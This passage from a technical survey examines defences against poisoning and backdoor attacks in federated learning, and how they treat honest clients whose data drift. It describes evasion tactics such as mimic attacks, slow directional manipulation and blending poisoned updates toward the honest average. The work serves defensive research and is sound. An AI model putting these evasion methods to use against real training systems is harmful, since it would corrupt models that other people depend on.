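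Drift can raise $B$ by changing the scale of a client's inputs. Suppose ten honest clients fit a line through the origin and agree almost exactly on the best slope. If one client's inputs double, the curvature of its squared-error loss quadruples, and so does its gradient at any given distance from the best slope. The smallest $B^2$ that fits rises from about 0 to 0.48, and the breakdown point falls from 50% to about 40%, even though the clients still agree on the best slope.

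### Later refinements

The 2023 limit still stands under its assumptions. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) show in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that ordinary gradient descent with a good robust aggregation rule reaches the minimum error up to a constant factor, provided the Byzantine share is low enough. They find this surprising because the method doesn't track which client sent which gradient. Tracking does matter when honest gradients are noisy samples from one distribution. But when heterogeneity is the problem, tracking clients across rounds can't reduce the worst-case error by more than that constant factor, presumably because an attacker can behave consistently from the start.

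Ruan and colleagues sharpen the bound for particular rules. If all that is known about a rule is its robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which limits its squared error relative to the variance of the honest updates, the best possible guarantee on the final squared gradient is of order

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1 - \kappa B^2} .$$

With ten clients, two of them attackers, and $B^2 = 0.5$, this error is $0.4G^2$ for the best possible coefficient of 1/3, but $2G^2$ for a rule with a coefficient of 1. Having each client send a running average of its gradients (momentum) removes the error due to random sampling but not the error due to heterogeneity. In experiments with 17 clients and very uneven data, robust rules remained less accurate than plain averaging even when nobody attacked.

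Privacy protection adds a further cost. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, study systems whose published results must barely depend on any one client's data. They prove that the squared distance from the best model is at least of order

$$\frac{G^2}{\mu^2}\left[\beta + (1+\beta)\,\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(n-f)^2}\right],$$

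where $\beta$ is again the Byzantine share, $d$ is the number of parameters and smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stricter privacy. Part of the proof uses three groups of clients whose data point in a positive direction, in the opposite direction and nowhere, much like the clients reporting 10, 0 and 5. If the share of attackers stays fixed, recruiting more clients shrinks the privacy term but not the attack term.

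### Backdoors and natural features

A similar ambiguity affects backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor's trigger from a natural feature. The paper assumes a defender who has the whole training set, so the difficulty doesn't come from the server's limited view in federated learning.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. A model could learn the same association from a set in which many cats really did wear hats. An attacker may not need to alter the training data, because a model trained on ordinary ImageNet can mistake other objects for a tennis ball when someone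 adds one to the picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports backdoors in models that nobody had poisoned.

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples, not a formal impossibility proof like that of Allouah and colleagues. They also identify the assumptions behind four families of defences, each of which can fail:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
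|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows this can make them blend in |
| The trigger has a restricted form, such as a small change to the image | The attacker can use something like a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Poisoned examples with correct labels may improve it |
| Features common enough to outnumber the poisoned examples suffice for good accuracy | Many important features are rare |

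They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with a feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with it. The feature's strength is $g(k+1) - g(k)$, the gain from adding one more such example. This assumption ties detection to the attack's success, since a backdoor works only if poisoned examples teach the model to respond to the trigger.

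To test the idea on eight attacks, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models per attack on random subsets of a poisoned CIFAR-10, usually half the images. They used these models to estimate how each training example affected each prediction, then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another and removed the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of the data. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 11–76% to 83–85% across the attacks, while accuracy on clean images fell by about one to three percentage points.

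The assumption at first failed in one of the eight set-ups. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, so even half the training set contained enough poisoned examples to teach the backdoor fully. Adding more had no effect, so the measured strength was about zero. Using 30% subsets solved the problem, but Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed it by looking at examples they knew were poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do.

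Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding one photograph can rapidly improve accuracy on that breed. A client that begins to see a new disease might supply equally influential examples, so a defence that removes the strongest feature could also remove those examples of genuine drift.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that these limits describe worst cases, and honest clients may differ in less damaging ways than their $G$ and $B$ allow. The evidence gives this objection considerable support. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) introduces Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC). Before aggregation, the server shortens the $k = \lfloor 2(f/n)(n-f) \rfloor$ longest gradients to the length of the next longest, which ensures that the combined gradient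 is never longer than the longest honest one.

If the honest gradients at the start of training are also bounded, ARC can beat the 2023 lower bound near the old breakdown point and raise the breakdown point towards one half. The added assumption rules out the very distant optima that the original proof relies on. In a test on handwritten digits with extreme heterogeneity, ten honest clients and one attacker, ARC raised accuracy under the worst of five attacks from about 15% to over 85%. But in the ten-client example, ARC would shrink each report of 10 to 5, and the server still wouldn't know which pair had lied.

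A related objection is that attackers won't necessarily send updates an honest client could have sent, since typical attacks leave traces such as enormous updates or reversed signs. An attacker who can only poison data does have fewer options, because the client's own software still computes the update. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that unrestricted Byzantine updates can harm a model's performance on new examples more than data poisoning can.

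A capable attacker can avoid leaving such traces, however. In the mimic attack described by Karimireddy and colleagues, every attacker copies the updates of the same honest client, so that client's data count too heavily. The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits, with five attackers among 25 clients and different clients holding different digits. The model reached 37% accuracy with Krum and 64% with the coordinate-wise median, compared with 93% with plain averaging. A server might notice identical updates, but adding a little noise would probably disguise the copying.

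Looking for traces of manipulation is still worthwhile because it limits how extreme a malicious report can be. If the server knows that honest reports lie between 0 and 10, it can reject a report of 1,000. The impossibility argument is about the damage attackers can still do with reports inside the believable range, which drift can widen.

Side information can also break the symmetry. The assumption that the server sees only the current updates fails if it has validation data or trustworthy records from earlier rounds, and the assumption that it doesn't know whom to trust fails if it knows that a particular client is honest. Suppose the server learns that one of the two clients reporting 10 is honest. The lowest possible honest average is now 4.375, with the other 10 and one of the 5s excluded, while the highest is still 6.25. The unavoidable error falls from 1.25 to about 0.94 but doesn't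 disappear. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods that use clean data at the server to score clients' trustworthiness, on the grounds that such data are often unavailable.

Finally, a server may need to detect harm, not intent. Under this objection, it may still be unclear which clients are honest, but the server no longer aims to recover their average. If it only wants a model that works well on certain examples, it can judge each update by its effect on the model's performance on them, whoever sent it. The server needs those examples to do this, so in practice the objection also requires dropping the assumption that it sees only updates.

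Testing on clean examples would probably miss a backdoor. In the eight set-ups of Khaddaj and colleagues, the poisoned models all scored 86% or 87% on clean images. Detecting the harm would require test images containing the trigger, or some other method.

The result also depends on whose data the server uses to test the updates. In the ten-client example, test data from the six clients reporting 5 would make 10 and 0 look equally harmful, while data from an honest hospital reporting 10 would make that hospital's update look useful.

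## Comparing a client with its peers and with its own past

Most detectors compare a client's update with other clients' updates from the same round or with its own earlier updates, without using test examples. The first comparison works if honest clients resemble one another, and the second works if each honest client changes little over time. When an honest client's data drifts, both conditions can fail in the same round.

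### Size, distance and direction

The simplest peer test uses an update's norm, $\lVert \Delta_i \rVert$, which measures the total size of the change to the model. A distance test, such as the one inside Krum, uses $\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$. Cosine similarity compares only directions:

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_j \rVert} .$$

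Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows all three measures for a model with two parameters, where the typical honest update is (3, 4).

| Update | Norm | Distance from typical | Cosine with typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling attack (30, 40) | 50 | 45 | 1 |
| Sign flip (−3, −4) | 5 | 10 | −1 |
| Attack blended with the typical update (3.5, 3.6) | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
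| Honest client after drift (4, −3) | 5 | 7.1 | 0 |

A norm test misses the sign flip and a cosine test misses the scaling attack, which is why many detectors use several measures. That doesn't help with the last two rows, because the honest client after drift looks far more suspicious on distance and direction than the blended attack does.

A norm test relies on honest clients needing model changes of similar size. When a client's data drift, the shared model usually fits the new data less well, so local training tends to produce a larger update. Distance and cosine tests rely on honest clients needing similar changes, a condition that concept drift at one client directly violates.

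### Treating the largest group as honest

Clustering sorts updates into groups, so a server can allow for some variety among honest clients. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) treats the dense majority as honest and learns from it what normal updates look like.

1. The server takes the part of each update that belongs to the model's last layer and computes the cosine similarities between clients.
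2. It splits the clients into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, and keeps the larger, denser group.
3. It does this for 5, 10 or 15 "safe rounds", in which it assumes there are no attackers. From the kept clients it calculates a mean similarity $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$.
4. In later rounds it accepts client $i$ only if its similarity score satisfies $|\text{sim}_i - \mu|/\sigma \leq z$, for a fixed cut-off $z$.

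The experiments used 50 clients, a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5 and attackers who relabelled one class as another. The main measure was recall on the attacked class, the share of its examples that the final model classified correctly. With 25% of clients malicious and five safe rounds, recall on a network traffic dataset was 76.8% with GShield and at most 0.2% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or FLAME (which combines clustering, clipping and added noise). On clothing images, recall was 92.3% with GShield and 80.5–88.8% with the other four methods.

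These are good results against label flipping, but they don't show how much the method harms honest clients. Sameera and colleagues report no false-positive rate, and the honest clients' data never changed. The method also necessarily rejects some honest clients, because K-means with two centres always produces two groups. Even in the safe rounds, when every client is supposed to be honest, the server discards the smaller group and leaves it out of the baseline.

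The baseline is then frozen, so the server can reject honest clients when drift reaches them at different times. Suppose the accepted range is 0.7 to 0.9, and each client's score is its average similarity to the others. Halfway through a drift, the data of five of ten honest clients has changed. If similarity is 0.9 within each half and 0.3 between the halves, every client scores (4 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3)/9 ≈ 0.57, and the server would reject all ten.

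The peer test in *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) also splits last-layer updates into two groups, but it labels the group with the higher average cosine similarity malicious. Tabassum and Wu reason that honest clients differ because they train on diverse data, while attackers resemble one another because they pursue a common goal. A tight cluster of clients can therefore count as evidence of honesty under GShield and of collusion under STAR-FL. Either rule could exclude honest hospitals when drift affects only a few that have bought the same scanner. GShield would discard them because they form a minority, and STAR-FL might label them malicious because their updates could be unusually alike.

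Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, argue that peer tests are unsuitable for honest clients with an unusual mix of classes. Excluding such a client may remove most of the examples of some class. In their tests on handwritten digits, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all did better as the clients' class mixes became more even. Gangwal and colleagues therefore score each client against its own earlier updates. This helps a clinic that has always differed from its peers, but not if the difference is recent.

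### A detector for industrial networks

*Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, by Alhelou, Singh and Wang, presents a system that deals with poisoning and honest drift together, which few others have done. The clients are devices on industrial networks that jointly train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal traffic. Traffic that it reproduces badly counts as a possible intrusion. Alhelou and colleagues took their data from Edge-IIoTset, a public collection of normal traffic and 14 kinds of attack, and split it among five clients with about 323,000 records each.

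The deployed defence works like this:

1. The server averages the first round's updates without screening.
2. In each later round it computes every client's norm, and the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those norms.
3. It flags any client whose norm exceeds $\mu + k\sigma$, with $k = 1$.
4. If it has flagged nobody, it uses FedAvg. Otherwise it runs Krum on all the updates, with the number of flagged clients as Krum's estimate of the number of attackers.

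An earlier version had separate tests for drift, which compared a client's current data with reference data from the start of training. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and asks whether chance could explain it. The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature's values into bins and computes

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

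where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the current and reference shares in bin $i$. The client counted as drifted if either test crossed its threshold on any of 42 features. The PSI threshold was 0.2. A feature that moves from an even split between two bins to 70/30 scores 0.17 and passes, while a move to 75/25 scores 0.27 and fails.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is much stricter with so many records. Alhelou and colleagues used a significance level of 0.05 divided by the number of features. With 323,000 records on each side, a gap of about half a percentage point between the two cumulative distributions would be significant at that level, so the test would probably detect changes too small to matter. Both tests also need the raw data, so they have to run on the client and rely on its honesty, as Korycki and Krawczyk's detector does.

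When the tests found drift, the server gave the client less weight, and the client trained for two extra passes on recent data. The simulation rescaled features in the data of 40% of the clients. Its results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of intrusions found).

| Simulated drift | F1 without mitigation | F1 with mitigation | Relative gain |
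|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.837 | 0.837 | – |
| Gradual, over six rounds | 0.712 | 0.825 | 15.9% |
| Sudden, at round 6 | 0.689 | 0.819 | 18.9% |

The paper's text reports a gain of 12–15%, but its F1 scores support the higher figures in the table. Mitigation recovered about 90% of the performance lost to drift.

Alhelou and colleagues nevertheless dropped the drift tests from the deployed version to save computation. They argue that the norm test catches abnormal updates whatever their origin, and that Krum then provides "implicit drift mitigation" by filtering them out. But the version with the drift tests adapted the model to drifted clients, while the deployed version tends to leave their data out. The recovery figures all come from the version with the tests, and no experiment measures the deployed version under drift alone.

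The norm threshold is also very low. Suppose five honest clients send updates with norms 9, 10, 10, 11 and 13. The mean is 10.6 and the standard deviation is 1.36, so the threshold is 11.96 and the last client's norm exceeds it. The server then switches to Krum, which keeps one update and discards four. If five honest norms are independent draws from the same normal distribution, at least one exceeds the threshold in about 90% of rounds.

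Raising $k$ wouldn't solve the problem, because one huge norm also inflates the mean and the standard deviation. Among five clients, no norm can be more than two standard deviations above the mean. Two attackers with equal norms can't exceed 1.22 standard deviations, so $k = 1.5$ would never flag them. The median absolute deviation, the middle value of the distances from the median, is much harder to inflate. In the example it is 1. A threshold three scaled deviations above the median, at 10 + 3 × 1.48 = 14.4, would accept the honest 13 and flag a 50.

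In the simulation where 40% of clients attacked by scaling up their updates 50 times, FedAvg's F1 fell to 0.43, compared with 0.827 for Krum and 0.821 for the median. FedAvg's recall was 100% and its precision 27%, so the model was presumably classifying almost all traffic as intrusions. This shows that robust aggregation stops a crude scaling attack. The evidence on how well the deployed detector identifies attackers comes instead from a trial on five Raspberry Pi computers.

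In the trial, client 3 multiplied its updates by 10, and client 5 flipped the sign of its updates. Client 5's data also drifted suddenly. Client 2 was honest, and its data drifted gradually.

| Round | Aggregation | Clients flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FedAvg | 0 | 0.836 |
| 2 | Krum | 2 | 0.831 |
| 3 | Krum | 1 | 0.824 |
| 4 | Krum | 1 | 0.820 |

The paper lists the flagged clients as "attackers" but reports only how many there were, not which. A pure sign flip leaves the norm unchanged, so if client 5 was flagged at all, the reason may have been its drift or ordinary variation. The second client flagged in round 2 could equally have been client 2, which was honest. In rounds 3 and 4 the server flagged one client each time, so if both attackers were still active, it missed at least one in each round. Five honest clients would also produce about one flag per round at this threshold.

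Round 2 also failed to meet Krum's size condition, which requires at least seven clients to tolerate two Byzantine ones, because it had only five. With $n = 5$ and $f = 2$, Krum scores each update by its distance to its single nearest neighbour, so if two colluding attackers sent identical updates, that distance would be zero and Krum would select one of them. The trial's attackers used different methods and did not have this advantage.

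The headline average F1 of 0.828 with 40% of clients malicious includes the first round, when nobody attacked. The other three rounds average 0.825, still close to the score without attacks. But these are overall scores after only four rounds, and they don't show how well the model worked on client 2's changed traffic. The claimed time saving is also doubtful. Alhelou and colleagues put the average at 4–5 seconds per round by assuming that FedAvg runs in 60% of rounds, but it ran in only one of the four. Their timings for each step imply an average of about 8 seconds, the same as running Krum in every round.

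### Predicting an update from earlier ones

A server that keeps each client's updates can ask whether the latest one fits the pattern. KeTS, the method of Gangwal and colleagues, gives every client a trust score of 1 and then lowers it each round by $\beta d$, with $\beta = 0.1$ and

$$d = \bigl(1 - \cos(\Delta_i^t, \Delta_i^{t-1})\bigr) + \lVert \Delta_i^t - \Delta_i^{t-1} \rVert .$$

If the cosine is negative, trust drops to zero at once. The server then looks for a gap in the distribution of trust scores and aggregates only the clients above it. Trust never rises, and a client at zero is never selected again.

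In the experiments, 20 of 100 clients sent updates optimised to damage the model. KeTS kept accuracy above 82% on handwritten digits under every attack, compared with 83.8% for FedAvg without an attack. The honest clients had uneven class mixes, but their data stayed fixed. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that label flipping would pass their test as benign, because a client that always trains on the same false labels behaves consistently. They suggest adding a conventional robust rule, such as the median, for such attacks.

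STAR-FL compares each update with a prediction built from the client's whole history, a running average in which recent updates count most. Tabassum and Wu write it as

$$R_i^t = \beta R_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta W_t ,$$

then take the cosine between the prediction $R_i^t$ and the actual update. Clients with steady behaviour should form a dense cluster of high scores, and the server flags the smaller cluster. As printed, the formula includes the current round's update in its own prediction. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and a client turns by 90 degrees while keeping the same length, the cosine is 0.71, where a prediction from past updates alone would give 0. That would make sudden changes harder to see.

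The simulated attackers poisoned their data only in every third round, which creates the inconsistency the test is meant to detect. With 30% of 20 clients malicious, the full defence cut the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 77.5% under FedAvg to 4.1%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.6%. Tabassum and Wu also tried attackers who poisoned every round and added noise, and the backdoor's success rate was 4.3%. But the full defence includes a robust aggregation step, so this result doesn't show that the history test caught them. Honest clients' data did not change during the experiments.

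A client's loss is cheaper to track than a full update. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, have each client report its loss $\ell$ and compute the relative change

$$\frac{|\ell_i^{t} - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Their method, FL-LTD, flags a client if the change is above an upper threshold. It also flags a client whose loss has almost stopped changing while still high, as a sign that it may not be training at all. The paper doesn't give the threshold values. A flagged client keeps taking part with less weight for a few rounds.

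Both rules can flag honest clients. If new equipment raises a hospital's loss from 0.2 to 0.6, the relative change is 200%. A clinic with difficult cases or noisy labels may reach a high loss that it can't improve on, which looks like stagnation. But an attacker can report any losses it likes, including ones that decline smoothly.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran only one experiment, with five clients, one of them malicious, training on handwritten digits for 20 rounds. FL-LTD reached 84% accuracy and FedAvg 41%. The malicious client reported false losses, but ordinary FedAvg doesn't use reported losses, so it is unclear why the false reports would harm FedAvg. The experiment also didn't test drift in honest clients' data. The result is weak evidence that loss trends can reveal poisoning.

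FedMAST, by Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, is the most elaborate of these designs. It measures 22 features of every update, such as its norm, its direction and how much of the change falls in the last layer. Three tests then vote, and two votes are enough to reject an update:

- The first compares the features with those of other clients in the round.
- The second looks at pairs of features. An attacker who disguises one may distort its partner.
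- The third compares the update with a record of updates the server accepted in earlier rounds.

A separate test tracks over time whether each client's changes to the model's inner layers spread over more directions than other clients' changes do. It keeps a moving average of this measurement, with 70% weight on the past and 30% on the newest value. Averaging shrinks independent random variation to about 42% of its original size but does not shrink a small bias that recurs every time, so the test can detect an attacker whose individual updates all look normal.

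This test starts only after a client has taken part five times. If 10 of 100 clients take part in each round, that takes about 50 rounds on average, and longer if participation is sparser. The test's threshold is the 85th percentile of the clients' scores or 0.5, whichever is higher. When the percentile is higher, about 15% of the eligible clients exceed the threshold even if none is malicious.

The main experiments ran for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 with six backdoor attacks. The attacks' average success rate was 1.5%, and ordinary accuracy was 94.8%. Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence. This attack blends the poisoned update towards an estimate of the honest average and brings its norm close to that of a typical honest update. FedMAST rejected all of these updates, while MultiKrum accepted 56%.

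FedMAST began these runs with a record of 50 attack-free rounds, which a real server may not have. In a test without one, it spent two rounds building a record and accepted the attacker's update in both. The backdoor's success rate reached about 20%, and FedMAST rejected all 98 later malicious updates. The two poisoned rounds in the record did not stop FedMAST from detecting that attack, but the paper tested only one attack this way.

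FedMAST rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but these errors fell very unevenly across clients, even though the clients' data never changed. Five client datasets had a rejection rate of 69.2% and accounted for a third of all wrongful rejections, which leaves a rate of about 10% for the rest. Label imbalance doesn't seem to explain the unevenness, because in the run that examined it, the most frequently rejected clients had class mixes much like the others.

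### Sudden drift and slow manipulation

Two further tests of KeTS show that comparing a client with its own past detects a change of direction, whether towards an attack or away from one. In the first, attackers behaved honestly until partway through, then began poisoning. Their updates reversed direction and their trust fell to zero. In the second, attackers poisoned from the start and then switched to genuine updates, and their trust also fell to zero.

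KeTS could also permanently remove a hospital with a new scanner if the hospital's next update is more than 90 degrees from its last one. None of the KeTS experiments includes such a client. In *FLTracer*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) write that "we sacrifice those clients" whose honest data change abruptly, although their system adapts to gradual changes.

Slow manipulation, by contrast, changes a client's updates little from one round to the next. Suppose an attacker's updates have length 1 and turn by 5 degrees per round. Consecutive updates have a cosine similarity of 0.996, but after 36 rounds the updates point opposite to their original direction. By then, KeTS would have deducted about 0.33 from the attacker's trust, whereas it would have deducted all of it for a sudden reversal. Whether KeTS can detect the attacker depends on how much trust the honest clients have lost over the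 same rounds. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which attackers evaded leading defences by keeping their updates consistent over many rounds.

An attacker who poisons from the first round does not need to change its updates gradually, because the server has no earlier honest updates from that client to compare them with. In most of Zhang and colleagues' backdoor experiments, the attackers instead train honestly for 200 rounds before they start poisoning. The researchers chose this setup on the grounds that backdoors take hold better once the model has settled.

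Updating the record of normal behaviour helps honest clients whose data drift slowly, but it also lets a patient attacker shift the record. FedMAST guards against this by adding only updates that rank in the less suspicious half of a round, and by adding nothing in rounds it flags as suspicious. However, under one attack, it flagged 98% of rounds. A server building its record during such an attack would record almost no honest drift, so the record would become more outdated the longer the attack lasted.

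### Using both comparisons

Combining the two comparisons gives four possible results, each with an honest and a malicious explanation.

| | Same as its own past | Different from its own past |
|---|---|---|
| **Like its peers** | Typical honest client, or an attacker who blends in | Drift shared with most clients, or an attacker who has stopped |
| **Unlike its peers** | Client that has always been unusual, or an attacker since round one | Isolated drift, or an attack that has just begun |

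Combining the two tests most clearly helps clients that have always been unusual. If the server rejects only clients that fail both, a rural clinic with rare cases can fail the peer test every time and still take part, as long as it passes the comparison with its own past. Suppose each test wrongly flags 10% of honest clients and catches 80% of attackers, and the tests' errors are independent. Rejecting only clients that fail both tests lowers the false positive rate to 1%, but also lowers detection to 64%. Rejecting clients that fail either test catches 96% of attackers but wrongly excludes 19% of honest clients.

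The two comparisons are not independent when a single client's data drifts suddenly. A hospital with a new scanner differs from its peers for the same reason it differs from its own past, so a second flag adds little information.

*STAR-FL* gives mixed evidence on whether combining the peer and history tests helps. With 10% of clients malicious on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate was 4.6% with the peer test alone, 6.5% with the history test alone and 4.2% with both. But accuracy on clean images of dogs, the class the attackers had targeted, was 69.2% with the peer test alone and 63.8% with both. On clothing images, the combination was slightly worse at stopping the backdoor than either test alone. The differences in success rate are small and could easily be noise.

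The paper is also inconsistent about how it combines the tests. The text describes removing only updates that both tests flag, but the algorithm removes any client that either test flags. If each test flags three of ten clients and one client is on both lists, the text's rule removes one client and the algorithm's removes five. The drop in accuracy on dogs would fit the algorithm's stricter rule.

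The FedMAST experiments make a better case for combining evidence, although the benefit depends on the attack. Subramanian and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured its performance while the attack was under way:

| Attack | Version | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates aligned with honest ones, layer by layer | Full | 99.7% | 23.0% | 1.2% |
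| | Without history | 67.5% | 18.2% | 5.7% |
| | Without the test of each client over time | 29.6% | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| Trigger split among four attackers | Full | 100% | 0% | 1.1% |
| | Without comparison with accepted updates | 100% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

Comparing clients with their own history raised detection of the aligned attack by 32 percentage points but also caused more false positives. It caught no additional attackers using the split trigger, but it wrongly flagged fewer honest clients. No single kind of evidence worked against every attack. The test over time flagged 89% of the aligned updates, which the other tests almost entirely missed, but it flagged none of the updates in another attack that the other tests always caught. These results are a strong reason to use several tests against varied attacks, but the honest clients' data was fixed, so the experiments can't show how the combined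 tests would affect a client whose data drifts.

### Shared and isolated shifts

Zhang and colleagues changed honest clients' data during an attack. FLTracer first looks for clients whose inner layers differ from the round's typical pattern. It predicts what each client will send next with a Kalman filter, which forecasts a system's next state from past measurements and corrects itself as new ones arrive. It then compares the size of each client's prediction error with everyone else's, so a shift that all clients share tends to cancel out.

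Every client in the experiment trained on daytime photographs from real driving for 200 rounds, then added images taken at dusk, and after another 100 rounds added night images. The backdoor attack began at round 200, when the dusk images were added. FLTracer blocked the backdoor, and the model performed about as well as one trained without an attack. Across five backdoor attacks on this dataset, FLTracer caught 97–100% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 0.1–3.8% of honest ones.

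That is good evidence that a server can follow a shift affecting every client while it screens for attackers. But no honest client changed alone, so the experiment doesn't cover the case in which Zhang and colleagues expect to sacrifice honest clients. FedMAST includes a related precaution. If the typical client in a round is extremely far from the historical record, the server stops using that distance because the record is probably out of date. Subramanian and colleagues did not test this precaution by changing honest clients' data.

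When drift is staggered, the result of a peer test depends on how many clients have already changed. If one of ten similar clients has changed, the test is likely to flag it. If five have changed, there is no majority to compare with, and if nine have, the one that hasn't changed looks suspicious. *DriftGuard* (Han, Wu and Varghese, 2026) handles such drift by dividing the model into parameters that all clients share and local parameters for groups of similar clients. The server retrains the shared parameters when drift is system-wide, and only a group's local parameters when that group has changed. The method is designed to adapt to honest drift, and a group of colluding attackers could presumably look like any other group.

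Several clients are unlikely to change together by coincidence. If each of 20 clients independently has a 1% chance of drifting in a given round, the probability that four or more drift in the same round is about 1 in 23,000. A common cause is much more plausible, but it could be an outbreak, a software update or an agreement among attackers.

If honest common causes occur once in 200 rounds and coordinated attacks once in 1,000, and both produce the same simultaneous change across clients, the odds are five to one in favour of honesty. Those odds come entirely from the assumed frequencies, because the simultaneous change rules out coincidence but does not help distinguish drift from collusion.

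Knowing what the affected clients have in common, such as being hospitals in a region with an outbreak, can help tell drift from manipulation, but an attacker's victims may also have something in common. Someone who exploits a flaw in one manufacturer's scanner software would compromise the same hospitals that a legitimate update to that software would affect.

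## Checking updates against validation data

A server with some trusted examples can judge an update by how it changes the model's performance on them, no matter how unusual the update looks. In the earlier ten-client example, such data could help the server choose between two explanations that it can't tell apart from the updates alone.

Suppose a server for a group of hospitals holds equal numbers of three kinds of chest X-ray. One hospital sends a typical update. A second has begun treating tuberculosis, which the others rarely see. An attacker controls a third hospital and has relabelled its pneumonia images as healthy.

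| X-rays | Current model | With the typical update | With the tuberculosis clinic's update | With the attacker's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 91% | 88% | 91% |
| Pneumonia | 84% | 86% | 83% | 35% |
| Tuberculosis | 20% | 20% | 65% | 20% |
| Average | 64.7% | 65.7% | 78.7% | 48.7% |

A peer test could flag both unusual updates. The validation test clears the tuberculosis clinic, whose update lowers accuracy on common images by a point or two but raises it on tuberculosis by 45 points. The breakdown by class matters because overall accuracy could fall if tuberculosis were rare in the test images, as in the earlier example of a rare subgroup.

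RONI, an older method that *FedGraM* (2025) describes, builds the shared model with and without each client's update and removes the clients whose updates raise the error most. Someone has to decide how many clients to remove. When the model is an equally weighted average of 100 clients' updates, leaving one out changes it very little, so the difference in error may be mostly noise.

### Trusted data as a reference direction

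FLTrust, a widely used defence, has the server train on its own trusted examples each round. This produces a reference update $\Delta_0$, and each client gets the trust score

$$s_k = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\bigr).$$

The server rescales each client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$, then averages the rescaled updates using these scores as weights. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) applies the method with 1,000 images, 100 per class, which the provider kept from an earlier stage of training on clean data.

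FLTrust weights an update by its cosine similarity to the server's reference update, without measuring whether the update improves the model. In the two-parameter example from the previous section, let the reference update be (3, 4). The honest client whose data have drifted sends (4, −3), which has a cosine of 0 with the reference and therefore gets no weight. The blended attack (3.5, 3.6) has a cosine of 0.99. FLTrust has the same weakness as a peer test, except that the server's data define what is normal.

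*FoggyTrust* (2026) raises this objection for clients with heterogeneous data. *XFED* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of shopping records with no attackers, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 60.2% as the share of trusted examples drawn from a single class rose from 10% to 90%. Some reference methods tolerate gaps in the trusted data better. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports that its method beat FLTrust even with three classes missing from the method's own trusted data.

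### FedVal

Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, score each client by its loss on the server's validation data, class by class, and use the scores as weights. They wanted to avoid removing a fixed number of clients per round, which can shut out clients with unique data. For client $d$ and $K$ classes, the score is

$$S_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\max\!\left(1, \left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right)\frac{s_1\,(\bar L_k - L_{k,d})}{\mathrm{MAD}_k} + C s_1\right].$$

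1. The server measures the client's loss $L_{k,d}$ on examples of class $k$ and subtracts it from $\bar L_k$, the average for all clients in the round. A positive difference means the client did better than average.
2. It divides the difference by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, a measure of spread, and multiplies by $s_1 = 3$.
3. If the clients' average loss on this class is above their average loss $\bar L$ on all classes, it multiplies the result by $(\bar L_k/\bar L)^{s_2}$. Gains on a neglected class therefore count for more.
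4. It adds $C s_1 = 9$ for every class, so that an average client has a positive score.
5. It sets negative totals to zero. Each client's weight is its share of the sum of scores.

The experiments also add a similar term for overall loss, but the calculations below omit it. The printed definition of $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is ambiguous because the text refers to validation samples but the formula divides by the number of clients. Here, $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ means the average distance of the clients' losses from their mean.

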